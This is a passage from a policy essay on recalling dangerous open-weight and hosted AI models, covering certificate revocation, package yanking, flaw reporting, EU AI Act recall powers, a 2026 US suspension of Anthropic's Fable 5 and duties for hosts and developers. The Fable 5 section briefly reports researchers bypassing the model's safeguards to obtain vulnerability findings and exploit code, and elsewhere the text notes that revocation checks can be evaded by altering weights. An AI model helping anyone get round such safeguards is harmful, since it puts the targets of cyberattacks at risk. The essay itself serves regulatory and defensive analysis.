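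Both the Act's reporting duty and the American catalogue apply only when there is evidence that attackers have already exploited a flaw; *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the two definitions. In the example, researchers found the dangerous ability before anyone had reported an attack, so a similar rule for models would have to start from a credible demonstration of such an ability.

### How browsers check a website's certificate

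When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. The secret half of the key stays on the bank's server. A thief who steals it can impersonate the bank on any network the thief controls, so the authority revokes the certificate. But the thief still has the key and a copy of the certificate, and both work in any browser that hasn't received notice of the revocation.

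Authorities publish signed lists of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Downloading a whole list to check one website is slow, so engineers also developed the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser query the authority live about a single certificate. But *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) reports that most browsers accept a certificate if they get no answer. This makes the check nearly useless against the thief, who controls the network and can block the request.

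Browser makers had reasons to allow connections when a revocation check got no answer. A hotel's Wi-Fi may block the check until the guest has logged in, and if browsers required an answer, a fault at one certificate authority could make all its customers' websites unreachable. The drawback became clear in 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed exposed the secret keys of many servers. *TLS hardening* (2014) describes browsers that never checked for revocation, or that tried to check, failed and connected anyway.

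In a stricter method, the website fetches a recent signed statement of its own status and sends it with the certificate. A certificate can require this statement, and a browser that supports the requirement refuses to connect without it. The method depends on websites setting it up, and few did. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a measurement in which servers supporting the method handled only 3% of certificates.

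*PKI Safety Net* is mainly about certificate authorities that are "too big to be revoked". If browsers stopped trusting a large authority because of a security failure, they would cut people off from every website it had vouched for, including the honest ones. Regulators could face the same difficulty with a widely used AI model. If thousands of hospitals and companies depended on it, revoking its certificate overnight might do more immediate harm than the danger that prompted the revocation, so a certifier might delay.

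Live checks also harm privacy, because the authority learns which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, gave this as its main reason for ending them on August 6, 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) writes that Let's Encrypt had been answering about 340 billion requests a month. It now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Browser makers can collect such lists and send every user a shortened version with the browser's updates, as Google did early on with Chrome, so that the browser doesn't need a live check.

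The industry is also making certificates expire sooner. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, but since January 2026 anyone can get one that lasts 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" and presents short lifetimes as a way to depend on it less. If a thief steals a key at a random time, its certificate has on average half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day certificate and just over three days for a 160-hour one. Industry rules will limit all such certificates to 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

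Expiry works better than revocation because browsers reliably reject expired certificates without needing a message from anyone. Revocation works only where someone checks a certificate's status and refuses to proceed if it has been revoked or its status is unavailable.

### Releases that are yanked but not deleted

Package registries, the sites where programmers download code libraries, also have to deal with faulty releases. Deleting a release can cause serious disruption. In 2016 a programmer removed an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and software around the world that depended on it could not be built until npm restored it.

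The main registries for Python and Rust let maintainers "yank" a release. The file stays on the server, but installation programs skip it when choosing a version for a new project. They still install it for projects that already specify that exact version. This steers new users away without breaking existing software.

A model host could offer the same option. Yanking would suit a model that gives poor answers in some languages, since a company that had tested it for another purpose could keep using it. For the model in the running example, the host would have to block the download instead, because a criminal would ask for exactly the yanked version.

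### Advisories, patches and status checks for models

An advisory for the model in the example could give its name and hash, the ability that the tests missed, and the derivatives known to share that ability. Companies would need the advisory in a form their software could read, as they do with CVE numbers.

A patch is harder to define for an AI model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what the equivalent of patching would be for AI systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) still asked how a data scientist could patch a model, for example by retraining it. The developer of an open-weight model can train a new version to refuse certain requests or to lose an ability, and publish it as a replacement.

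Whether people install the replacement depends on whom the fault hurts. A model that writes insecure code harms its own users, so most of them will want the new version. But if a model is good at breaking into other people's computers, the users who pose the greatest risk want to keep the old one.

To check whether a model has been revoked, the program that loads it could calculate the file's hash and look it up in a list of revoked models. Downloading the whole list would avoid revealing to a central registry who runs which model. The program would also need a rule for when it cannot get a recent list. A hospital would not want its software to stop because of an internet fault, so the program might accept a signed list up to a week old and refuse to run the model after that.

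Someone who controls the computer can remove such a check or get past it by slightly altering the weights. Browsers are less exposed to this problem because their check protects the user from impostors. A criminal running a dangerous model gains nothing from the check. It would mainly help honest companies that had missed the advisory, and there could be many of them, judging by the Log4j figures.

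Short-lived certificates would help with operators who don't read revocation notices. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes an expiry date for each certificate. If a hospital's certificate lasted 30 days and renewed automatically, a regulator could end it by refusing the next renewal, even if nobody at the hospital read the notice.

Signing lets people confirm where a model came from. The developer calculates hashes of the model's files and signs them with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the files match those the developer signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A signature lets users detect a tampered copy, but it does not show that the model is safe, and a dangerous model's signature would still be valid after the model's certification was revoked. People who modify a model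 could also sign a statement of which model they started from. This would make such records harder to forge but would not expose someone who left out the original model.

Companies also need to know which models they have. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep one. If these inventories included model hashes, a company could search them once to find every product containing the revoked model. Sonatype warns that developers often load models directly from Hugging Face in ways that bypass these inventories. A company might then believe it had removed a model that one of its programs still used.

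Customers of an inference provider cannot check a model's hash because they never see the file. In August 2026, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models and seven companies that host models from several developers. None of the nine developers published information that would let an outsider verify that the model answering requests was the one in its safety documents. A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes, as happened with "deepseek-chat". Six of the seven hosts met three of the study's four transparency criteria but did not fully disclose changes such as compression. If a provider said it had stopped running a revoked model, its customers would have no way to verify the claim.

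### Where to report a flaw in an AI model

The right people have to hear about a flaw before anyone can issue an advisory. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a centre to pass reports on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could tag reports so that organisations can subscribe to the ones relevant to them. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity.

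A follow-up study, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found the existing arrangements poor. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. AI researchers often did not know where to send a report, and the study found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 82% of AI vendors had no disclosure policy specific to AI.

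Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI. Someone who finds a flaw answers six required questions, and the tool produces a machine-readable report that the finder can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, databases and security agencies. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it, but its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to faster fixes. They leave the handling of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, so a report would not automatically reach the makers of derivative models.

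Sending a report to more people raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking during the embargo. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%, but with 40 it is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a collection of reports would attract attackers, and their tool does not store reports centrally.

FLARE-AI already makes an exception for flaws that involve sexual images of children. It directs the finder to the proper authorities instead of sending the report out, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. A report that shows how to get a working cyberattack out of an open-weight model could also need a restricted channel, because the evidence would serve as instructions.

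*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, warns that publicity about AI vulnerabilities can discourage companies from disclosing them or even looking for them. A developer that would lose its certificate over a flaw has a further reason not to disclose it. This is an argument for letting people who find flaws report them directly to the certifier, whether or not the developer also has a duty to do so.

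### Warning about a danger that no patch can remove

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix will be ready when the embargo ends. If published weights have a dangerous ability, no fix will reach the copies that criminals hold, so disclosing the ability could attract more attackers without giving users an update that stops them.

A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Suppose publication multiplies the number of attacks people attempt by *k*, while the warning lets defenders stop a share *d* of them that would otherwise have succeeded. Publication reduces harm only if

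*k* × (1 − *d*) < 1

If attacks triple after the announcement, defenders have to stop more than two thirds of them for publication to help. With an ordinary software flaw, *d* can be high because the update blocks the attack completely wherever people install it. With a model that is good at cyberattacks in general, defenders have to strengthen many systems, so *d* will probably be lower, at least at first.

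Browser and operating system makers can still run the same model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds, and hospitals can disconnect old machines from the internet. But they need to know about the danger, preferably before criminals do. Secrecy also becomes less valuable with time. If one group of researchers found the ability six months after release, others can find it too, and some may already have done so without telling anyone.

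How much detail to publish also matters. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) suggests that developers should label models with any known offensive abilities, though criminals could read the labels too. A certifier could instead publish a notice that the model had failed a security requirement and should not be used, and give the test results only to organisations that needed them. Skilled attackers would guess what this meant and start testing, but the notice would not give less skilled ones a working method.

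In the example, the researchers could first tell the developer, the certifier and a coordinator such as CERT, which would warn the host, the main inference providers and the makers of the software most at risk. Since there is no patch to wait for, they would have to set an end date for the embargo in advance. If people download the model 10,000 times a day, a two-week embargo would allow another 140,000 downloads. The host could suspend downloads immediately, but users would notice that a popular model was missing and ask why.

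## What a developer can be ordered to do

Whoever receives a warning decides whether to act on it, but a government can also order the developer to act. Such an order can work fast when the developer still controls the model, as the US government showed in June 2026.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations that use it to defend computer networks. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the company received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was cutting off every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5*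 (2026) explains that it did this because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

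The essay expresses doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never sees the weights. The same argument appears in a lawsuit filed on June 23.

Anthropic also disputed the government's reason. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. It objected to "recalling a commercial model" over such a narrow bypass and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

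The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the rest of the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company also promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It described these as its own commitments, and it is unclear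 how far the government had insisted on them.

The shutdown was possible because the models were hosted and their weights had stayed with Anthropic and its cloud partners. The same control let Anthropic restore access to a chosen list of organisations first, then give everyone the repaired safeguards at once. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for internal tools that sent requests to the models automatically, perhaps through another company's platform.

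The order made a difference because Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. But there is no evidence that the order prevented an attack. The models that could reproduce the exploit included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, and the US government had no way to switch it off.

### The same order against open weights

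Suppose Anthropic had published the weights on June 9. When the letter arrived three days later, the company could have deleted its download page and closed its own service, but foreigners who had already downloaded the model would have kept using it. The new classifier would not have helped much either, because people running their own copies could have left it out.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers access to weights much more likely to count as a transfer of technology than access to answers, so the government would have a better legal case for controlling downloads than chats, although downloads are harder to control in practice. But the export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export licensing because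 nobody can contain them after publication. An export order might therefore stop a developer from publishing weights, but in the running example it would come six months after they were published.

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, reflected this limit. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the final text defined as stopping the model's training and the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. The definition didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a developer could have published weights and still complied. The drawback is that the requirement was weakest for developers whose models were hardest to stop, since a company that had published its model and closed its own service would have had nothing left to shut down.

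### The European power to order a recall

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring such a request, up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for a developer with a turnover of €100 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

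The Commission can request these steps "where necessary and appropriate". A separate clause lets it demand safety measures after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition or require the provider to have broken a rule. It could therefore apply in the running example, where the developer was honest but the tests missed something.

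A national authority can start the process by asking the Commission to use its powers, and a company that builds products on the model can start it by complaining. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also send a formal alert if a majority of its members agree. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must then decide within two weeks whether to act.

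The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal talks with the provider and may use formal powers if talks are not enough. Before requesting a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. This could work well for open weights, since the developer knows better than the Commission which customers it can contact and how soon it could train a replacement.

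The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides a faster route for emergencies. When there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as stopping a provider from making a model available. It needs prima facie evidence that the provider has infringed the Act, so a compliant developer could be harder to stop quickly than a non-compliant one, even if their models were equally dangerous. The Commission can also request a model's weights when evaluating it. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

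The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. By the end of August the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond. The spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

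The Commission does not seem to have recalled a model yet, and it may lack the staff to do so often. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

### What recall could mean for a publisher of weights

The Commission also does not seem to have explained how a developer should recall weights that anyone can download. The closest thing to official guidance is the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which most leading developers follow. It commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks become unacceptable. It gives changes to licences and usage restrictions as examples of how to restrict a model, but no examples of a recall.

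Their code does end a developer's duty to guard a model's weights against theft once the developer publishes or securely deletes them. Nobody needs to steal published weights, because anyone can download them.

The Act defines the recall of an AI system by its aim, so a recall of published weights would probably require a serious effort but not success. The rules on fines support this reading, since the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. If copies remained in use, a developer that had taken down every page it controlled and written to every customer it knew would have a good defence, but one that had kept no records of its business customers might not.

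The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three exemptions for open-source developers. They need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities, they need not prepare it for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Commission can still request a recall, and none of the exemptions applies if the model poses systemic risk.

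The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The small open-weight model in the example might not meet this second test, because it could be capable of serious cyberattacks and still be well behind the best closed models by the time anyone noticed. The Commission would then have to rely on its general power to request a withdrawal, or argue that the model's impact was great enough to qualify.

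### Possible duties after revocation

Lawmakers who want more certainty could list the developer's duties in advance. For each duty, they would need to know whether a developer can carry it out, whether anyone can check that it has, and whether it would reduce harm.

| Duty | Can the developer do it? | Can a regulator verify it? | Likely effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop distribution | Yes, on its own pages and services | Yes | Fewer new copies |
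| Notify known downloaders | Only those whose details it kept | The sending, but not the response | Honest users can stop |
| Publish an advisory | Yes | Yes | Helps defenders, but may attract attackers |
| Supply a safer successor | If it has the money and skill | Partly, by testing | Some honest users switch |
| End the licence | Depends on the licence | The notice, but not most private use | Mainly affects businesses |
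| Delete retained copies | Yes | Only with difficulty | Usually small, and may hinder research |
| Pay compensation | If it has the money | Yes | Repairs some losses and encourages care before release |

An order to stop distribution should take effect immediately, as the one against Anthropic did. A notice period gives users time to copy the model, and Civitai's users copied thousands of models during one. The order should cover the download page, the developer's own API, and any cloud company that supplies the model under a contract the developer can end. The developer can also ask hosts to remove copies posted under other accounts, but it can't force them to.

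A developer can notify only the users it can identify, which depends on choices it made before release. It will know its paying customers, but perhaps nobody else. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act let developers verify users' identities without losing open-source status, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. A developer could therefore keep a list of downloaders and still claim the open-source exemptions. A regulator could ask for that list and records of the notices sent, then contact a sample of recipients to check whether the notice arrived.

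The AI Act already contains something like a duty to publish an advisory. It requires developers of systemic-risk models to keep their documentation for other companies up to date, including the description of what the model can do. The discovery in the example would make the old description wrong. A regulator would still need to control the timing and detail of the correction, because any warning about an unpatchable model is risky. Samwald and colleagues also suggest that developers watch software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of how people use a model. A publisher of weights can do this even though it never sees its users' requests.

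A safer successor is the most useful remedy for a company that depends on the model, and the most expensive for the developer. The developer may have to retrain the model without some of its data, then test whether a little fine-tuning restores the dangerous ability. If the successor is much worse than the original, users will keep using the original. The developer might be tempted to present its next, more powerful model as the replacement, and a certifier should test that as a new model. In some cases, a few months of free access to a hosted version would help businesses that relied on the original more than another set of weights.

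The hardest part of claiming compensation is usually proof. If a gang encrypts a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn which model the gang used, or whether another would have worked just as well. Companies that had to replace the model could prove their costs more easily. Compensation doesn't undo an attack, but the prospect of paying it gives a developer a reason to test more carefully. A complete defence in court, like the one California first proposed in SB 813, would largely remove that reason.

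These duties can begin at different times. In the example, the regulator could order the developer to stop distribution on the first day and contact its business customers within two days. A detailed advisory could wait until the makers of the most exposed software had received their private warning. The developer might have a month to report whether it could produce a successor, since it could not credibly promise to build one overnight.

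### Why ending the licence does little

Whether a developer can end a model's licence for every copy, which may seem the closest thing to a recall, depends on the terms it set before release. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight models use, grants copyright permission that is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. Meta's Llama licences let the company end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model, but a fault in the model itself is not a breach by the user.

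A developer could write a new kind of licence that ends for everyone when a certifier revokes the certificate. The developer would probably then lose the EU's open-source exemptions, because the Commission's guidelines require a guarantee that the original provider won't use its intellectual property rights to restrict how people use the model. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemptions anyway, so this loss wouldn't affect their developers. A developer of a small, fairly harmless model would have more to lose from such a clause and less reason to include it.

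There is also some doubt about whether copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates them during training and no person chooses the individual numbers. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it as a contract, which would exclude someone who got the file from a friend without agreeing to any terms. Even if a user clearly breached the licence, the developer would have to find them and sue. It may not want to spend money suing its own users, and a certifier normally can't sue in its place.

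The main benefit would be that companies' lawyers would tell them to stop using the model. A bank that learns it no longer has a licence will probably stop without waiting for a lawsuit, but a criminal who is already breaking computer-crime law won't worry about copyright. A law directly prohibiting the use of a revoked model would be clearer and would not depend on the developer's willingness to enforce the licence.

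### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have already made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had developed with users' photographs, and some of the photographs themselves. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

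These orders aim to take away what a company gained from data it should not have had or used. They suit a model that exists only on one company's systems, where deleting it ends its use. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. That gives executives a personal reason to tell the truth, but it doesn't prove that nothing remains.

In 2023 the FTC went further in its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to delete theirs. A similar duty would be reasonable for the developer in the example if it were limited to known customers and partners, because the developer could show that it had instructed them but could not answer for people it did not know about.

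Deleting the developer's own copy of a published model would achieve little and could do harm. Researchers may need the original to identify derivatives or test defences, and a court may need it as evidence. Deleting unpublished material could make more sense. Many developers have a version of the model without its trained refusals, and they may still have training data that taught it the dangerous skill. The regulator should normally require them to keep this material under strict security until the investigation ends, and only then decide whether any of it should be deleted.

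### When there is nobody to give the order to

These duties work only if the developer exists, has money and pays attention to the regulator. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and the Commission counts a model's first upload to a public download site as placing it on the market. A Chinese developer with European customers has something to lose if it is fined, but one with no office, property or customers in Europe could ignore the fine.

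A foreign developer may also be able to avoid responsibility altogether. If it clearly excludes use in the EU, and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The regulator then has a company in Europe to hold responsible, but that company didn't train the model and may not be able to repair it. Private users in Europe may still be able to download the model from a foreign website, even if the developer's terms prohibit it.

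A bankrupt developer may have dismissed everyone who could build a successor, and whoever manages the bankruptcy has a duty to preserve money for creditors. Stopping distribution would still cost little, but an order to retrain the model would probably fail. Someone may buy the company's files and accounts, including its unpublished models, so certification rules should transfer the developer's duties to the buyer.

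Almost no order can reach an anonymous developer, because the regulator has nobody to deliver it to. A certifier can avoid this problem for the models it certifies by refusing applications that lack a verified legal name and a representative who can receive orders. This wouldn't help with anonymous derivatives of certified models. For those, and for foreign developers who don't answer, the regulator would have to turn to the companies that distribute or run the files.

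### Money set aside before release

A certifier could also require financial security, such as a bond. The developer deposits money or pays a financial company to guarantee it, and the regulator can use the money if the developer fails in its duties. A 1977 American law generally requires a company to post a bond before it gets a permit for a surface coal mine. If the company abandons the mine, the government uses the bond to restore the land.

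The case for such security goes back to the "judgment-proof problem", which the economist Steven Shavell named in 1986. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it may ignore any harm beyond that. Suppose an open-weight model has a 1% chance of causing €500 million of damage, and its developer has €20 million in assets. The expected harm is €5 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only €200,000. A test that costs €1 million and halves the risk would prevent €2.5 million of expected harm, but the developer would lose money by running it because its own expected loss would fall by only €100,000.

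Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers were able to judge the risk. Full cover for the model above would cost around €5 million before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the test halved the premium, the developer would gain by paying for the test. But insurers have little history to estimate how likely a model is to cause serious damage. They also prefer many small, unrelated losses, whereas one open-weight model could contribute to thousands of attacks in the same month. They might refuse cover or exclude the kind of attack that worries regulators most.

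A bond that covers only the cost of the developer's duties would be more practical. Those duties might include notifying customers, testing the main derivatives and running a hosted replacement for a while. If they cost €2 million, the regulator could ask for that amount, however large the possible damage. It could return the money in steps as the developer met measurable targets, a gentler version of the payments in the Volkswagen settlement.

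Unlike a mining bond, which can pay to repair the land, a bond on a model can't pay to undo its release. A bond that lasted as long as the danger might never expire, so lawmakers would have to choose a period, perhaps two or three years, by which time most businesses would have moved to newer models. Victims of an attack after that period would get nothing from the bond.

### Would these duties discourage open release?

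Open-weight developers have a serious objection to these obligations. They release their models, often for free, and would then be responsible for what strangers do with them. A large company can afford a bond of €2 million, but a university laboratory may not be able to. This could reduce the number of open models and give more power to the few firms that sell hosted ones. Some developers would publish without a certificate or from another country, and the regulator would then know less about their models.

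The objection is strongest against open-ended compensation and compulsory insurance. A premium of €5 million would stop many releases, including some that would never have hurt anyone, because neither the insurer nor the developer can tell beforehand which releases will cause harm. The objection is much weaker against the simpler duties of taking down a page, correcting a description and writing to known customers, which cost little and don't require the developer to control strangers. These duties also avoid Howard's complaint about SB 1047, that it demanded a promise nobody could honestly make, because they cover only the developer's own actions.

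Regulators could also exempt most models by requiring a bond only above a certain level of tested ability, and public funds could cover the bond for universities. A small laboratory with a harmless language model would then not need one, but the rule would rely heavily on tests that can miss abilities, as they did in the example.

Placing no duties on open-weight developers would also influence how developers choose to release their models. Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days over a bypass that it considered minor. Had it published the weights, the government could have stopped only Anthropic's own distribution and services. If regulators are strict with hosted models because they can be, and require nothing of open-weight developers because a full recall is impossible, they will reward the kind of release that is hardest to correct. Some discouragement of open release is therefore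 justified for the most dangerous models. For other models, a developer should have to take the easy steps promptly but should not have to guarantee what happens to other people's copies.

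## What hosts, cloud providers and users can be required to do

Many of the computers that hold other people's copies belong to companies that a government can reach directly. In the running example, a regulator could write to the host, the main inference providers, and the hospitals and banks that use the model on the first day. It could not write to all the private users, because nobody knows who they are.

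### Removing files from hosts

A host has to act on a revocation only if a law forbids distributing the revoked model or lets an authority order its removal. If the EU had such a law, its Digital Services Act would supply most of the procedure. Under that Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material its users upload unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. The Act takes its definition of illegal content from other laws, so it would cover revoked models without an amendment if another law banned their distribution.

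In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most lawsuits over their users' uploads, so Congress would have to create a specific duty. It did this in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The EU's rules on terrorist material are stricter and give hosts one hour after an official order.

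A duty to remove identical copies suits model files because a host can find them by hash, whatever name the uploader chose. Hugging Face already stores a hash for each large file, so the search would take little work, though handling disputes would take more. The duty should probably cover only files whose hashes are on a list maintained by the regulator, since tests for altered copies produce too many false matches for automatic removal. The regulator could add an altered copy's hash once somebody had confirmed that the copy shared the original's dangerous ability.

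An uploader can still evade the list with a trivial change to the file, and the regulator then has to find the new version. For files shared over BitTorrent, the regulator could send orders only to the websites that index them.

Hosts could fairly object that such a law would lead them to take down harmless models too if it punished them only for leaving revoked ones online. American courts might also treat a removal order as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. For a revocation, these might include published reasons, a fast appeal, and an order that lapses after a few weeks unless a judge confirms it.

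### Refusing to run the model

An inference provider knows which models it offers, and every request for one passes through its machines, so it can stop running a model within minutes. It can also restrict how a model is used, because it has the same control over its own copy as the developer of a hosted model. A regulator could let the provider keep serving existing customers for 60 days if it added filters against cyberattack requests and watched for misuse. That would give the hospital time to test a replacement.

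A law could impose this duty directly, but a developer may also be able to impose it by contract. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, requires high-revenue companies to sign a separate agreement before they resell the model as a service. A developer could include a term in such agreements that ends them when a certifier revokes the model's certificate. This would work better than ending a public licence, because the developer knows who has signed, and large companies have money to lose in a lawsuit.

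The provider would lose some revenue, and its customers would have to move. A dishonest provider could keep running the model, or a close derivative, under another name. Customers couldn't tell, so the regulator would need the right to inspect the provider's servers and compare hashes.

Cloud companies that rent out machines usually don't know what their customers run. To find out, they would have to search the files of hospitals, law firms and competitors, and encryption would often prevent that. It would be more reasonable to require them to remove the revoked model from any catalogue of models they offer, act on specific reports about a customer, and know who is renting large numbers of AI chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Reports of training runs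 would not reveal a customer who only uses a finished model, because using a model takes far less computing power than training one.

How much cloud companies can achieve depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 20 of them just to hold the uncompressed model. Few people own that much hardware, so most private users would have to rent it. A criminal with a model that fits on a good laptop doesn't need a cloud company. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Rented computing is a plausible chokepoint for the very largest models but a poor one for small ones.

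### Bans that let people keep what they have

American regulators have recently acted twice against technology already in use. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from supplying its antivirus software in the United States, because of the Russian government's potential influence over the company. New sales had to stop on July 20 and updates for existing customers on September 29. People could legally keep using the software, though the department warned that it would become less safe.

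Stopping the updates was effective because antivirus software has to recognise new malware, and an old version soon misses most of it. Kaspersky could also still change the software on its customers' computers remotely. That September it replaced its program on many of them with UltraAV, another company's product, which was close to a recall. Some customers complained that they hadn't expected the change. The developer in the running example can't reach copies of its model this way, and the model doesn't need updates.

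The other case involves an authorisation that is very like a certificate. Many electronic devices need one from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone may import or sell them in the country. In November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies on its list of security threats, but it left their earlier authorisations in force. In October 2025 it adopted a procedure for banning further imports and sales of equipment it had already authorised, but it did not require people to stop using equipment they had bought.

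Congress created a programme to pay smaller telephone companies to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment already in their networks. The original $1.9 billion covered only about 40% of the approved costs, and in December 2024 Congress authorised about $3 billion more. A downloaded model is free, but a company that has to replace one still pays to test the new model and rebuild its software. A small hospital that relied on the certificate in good faith would have a reasonable claim to help with these costs.

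The legal powers behind these bans don't fit the running example well, because they depend on where a product comes from. The Commerce Department acted against Kaspersky under rules about technology from "foreign adversaries", which could cover a Chinese model but not an American or French one with the same dangerous ability. Those rules are based on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict "informational materials". Judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's measures against TikTok. A developer might argue that model weights are informational materials too.

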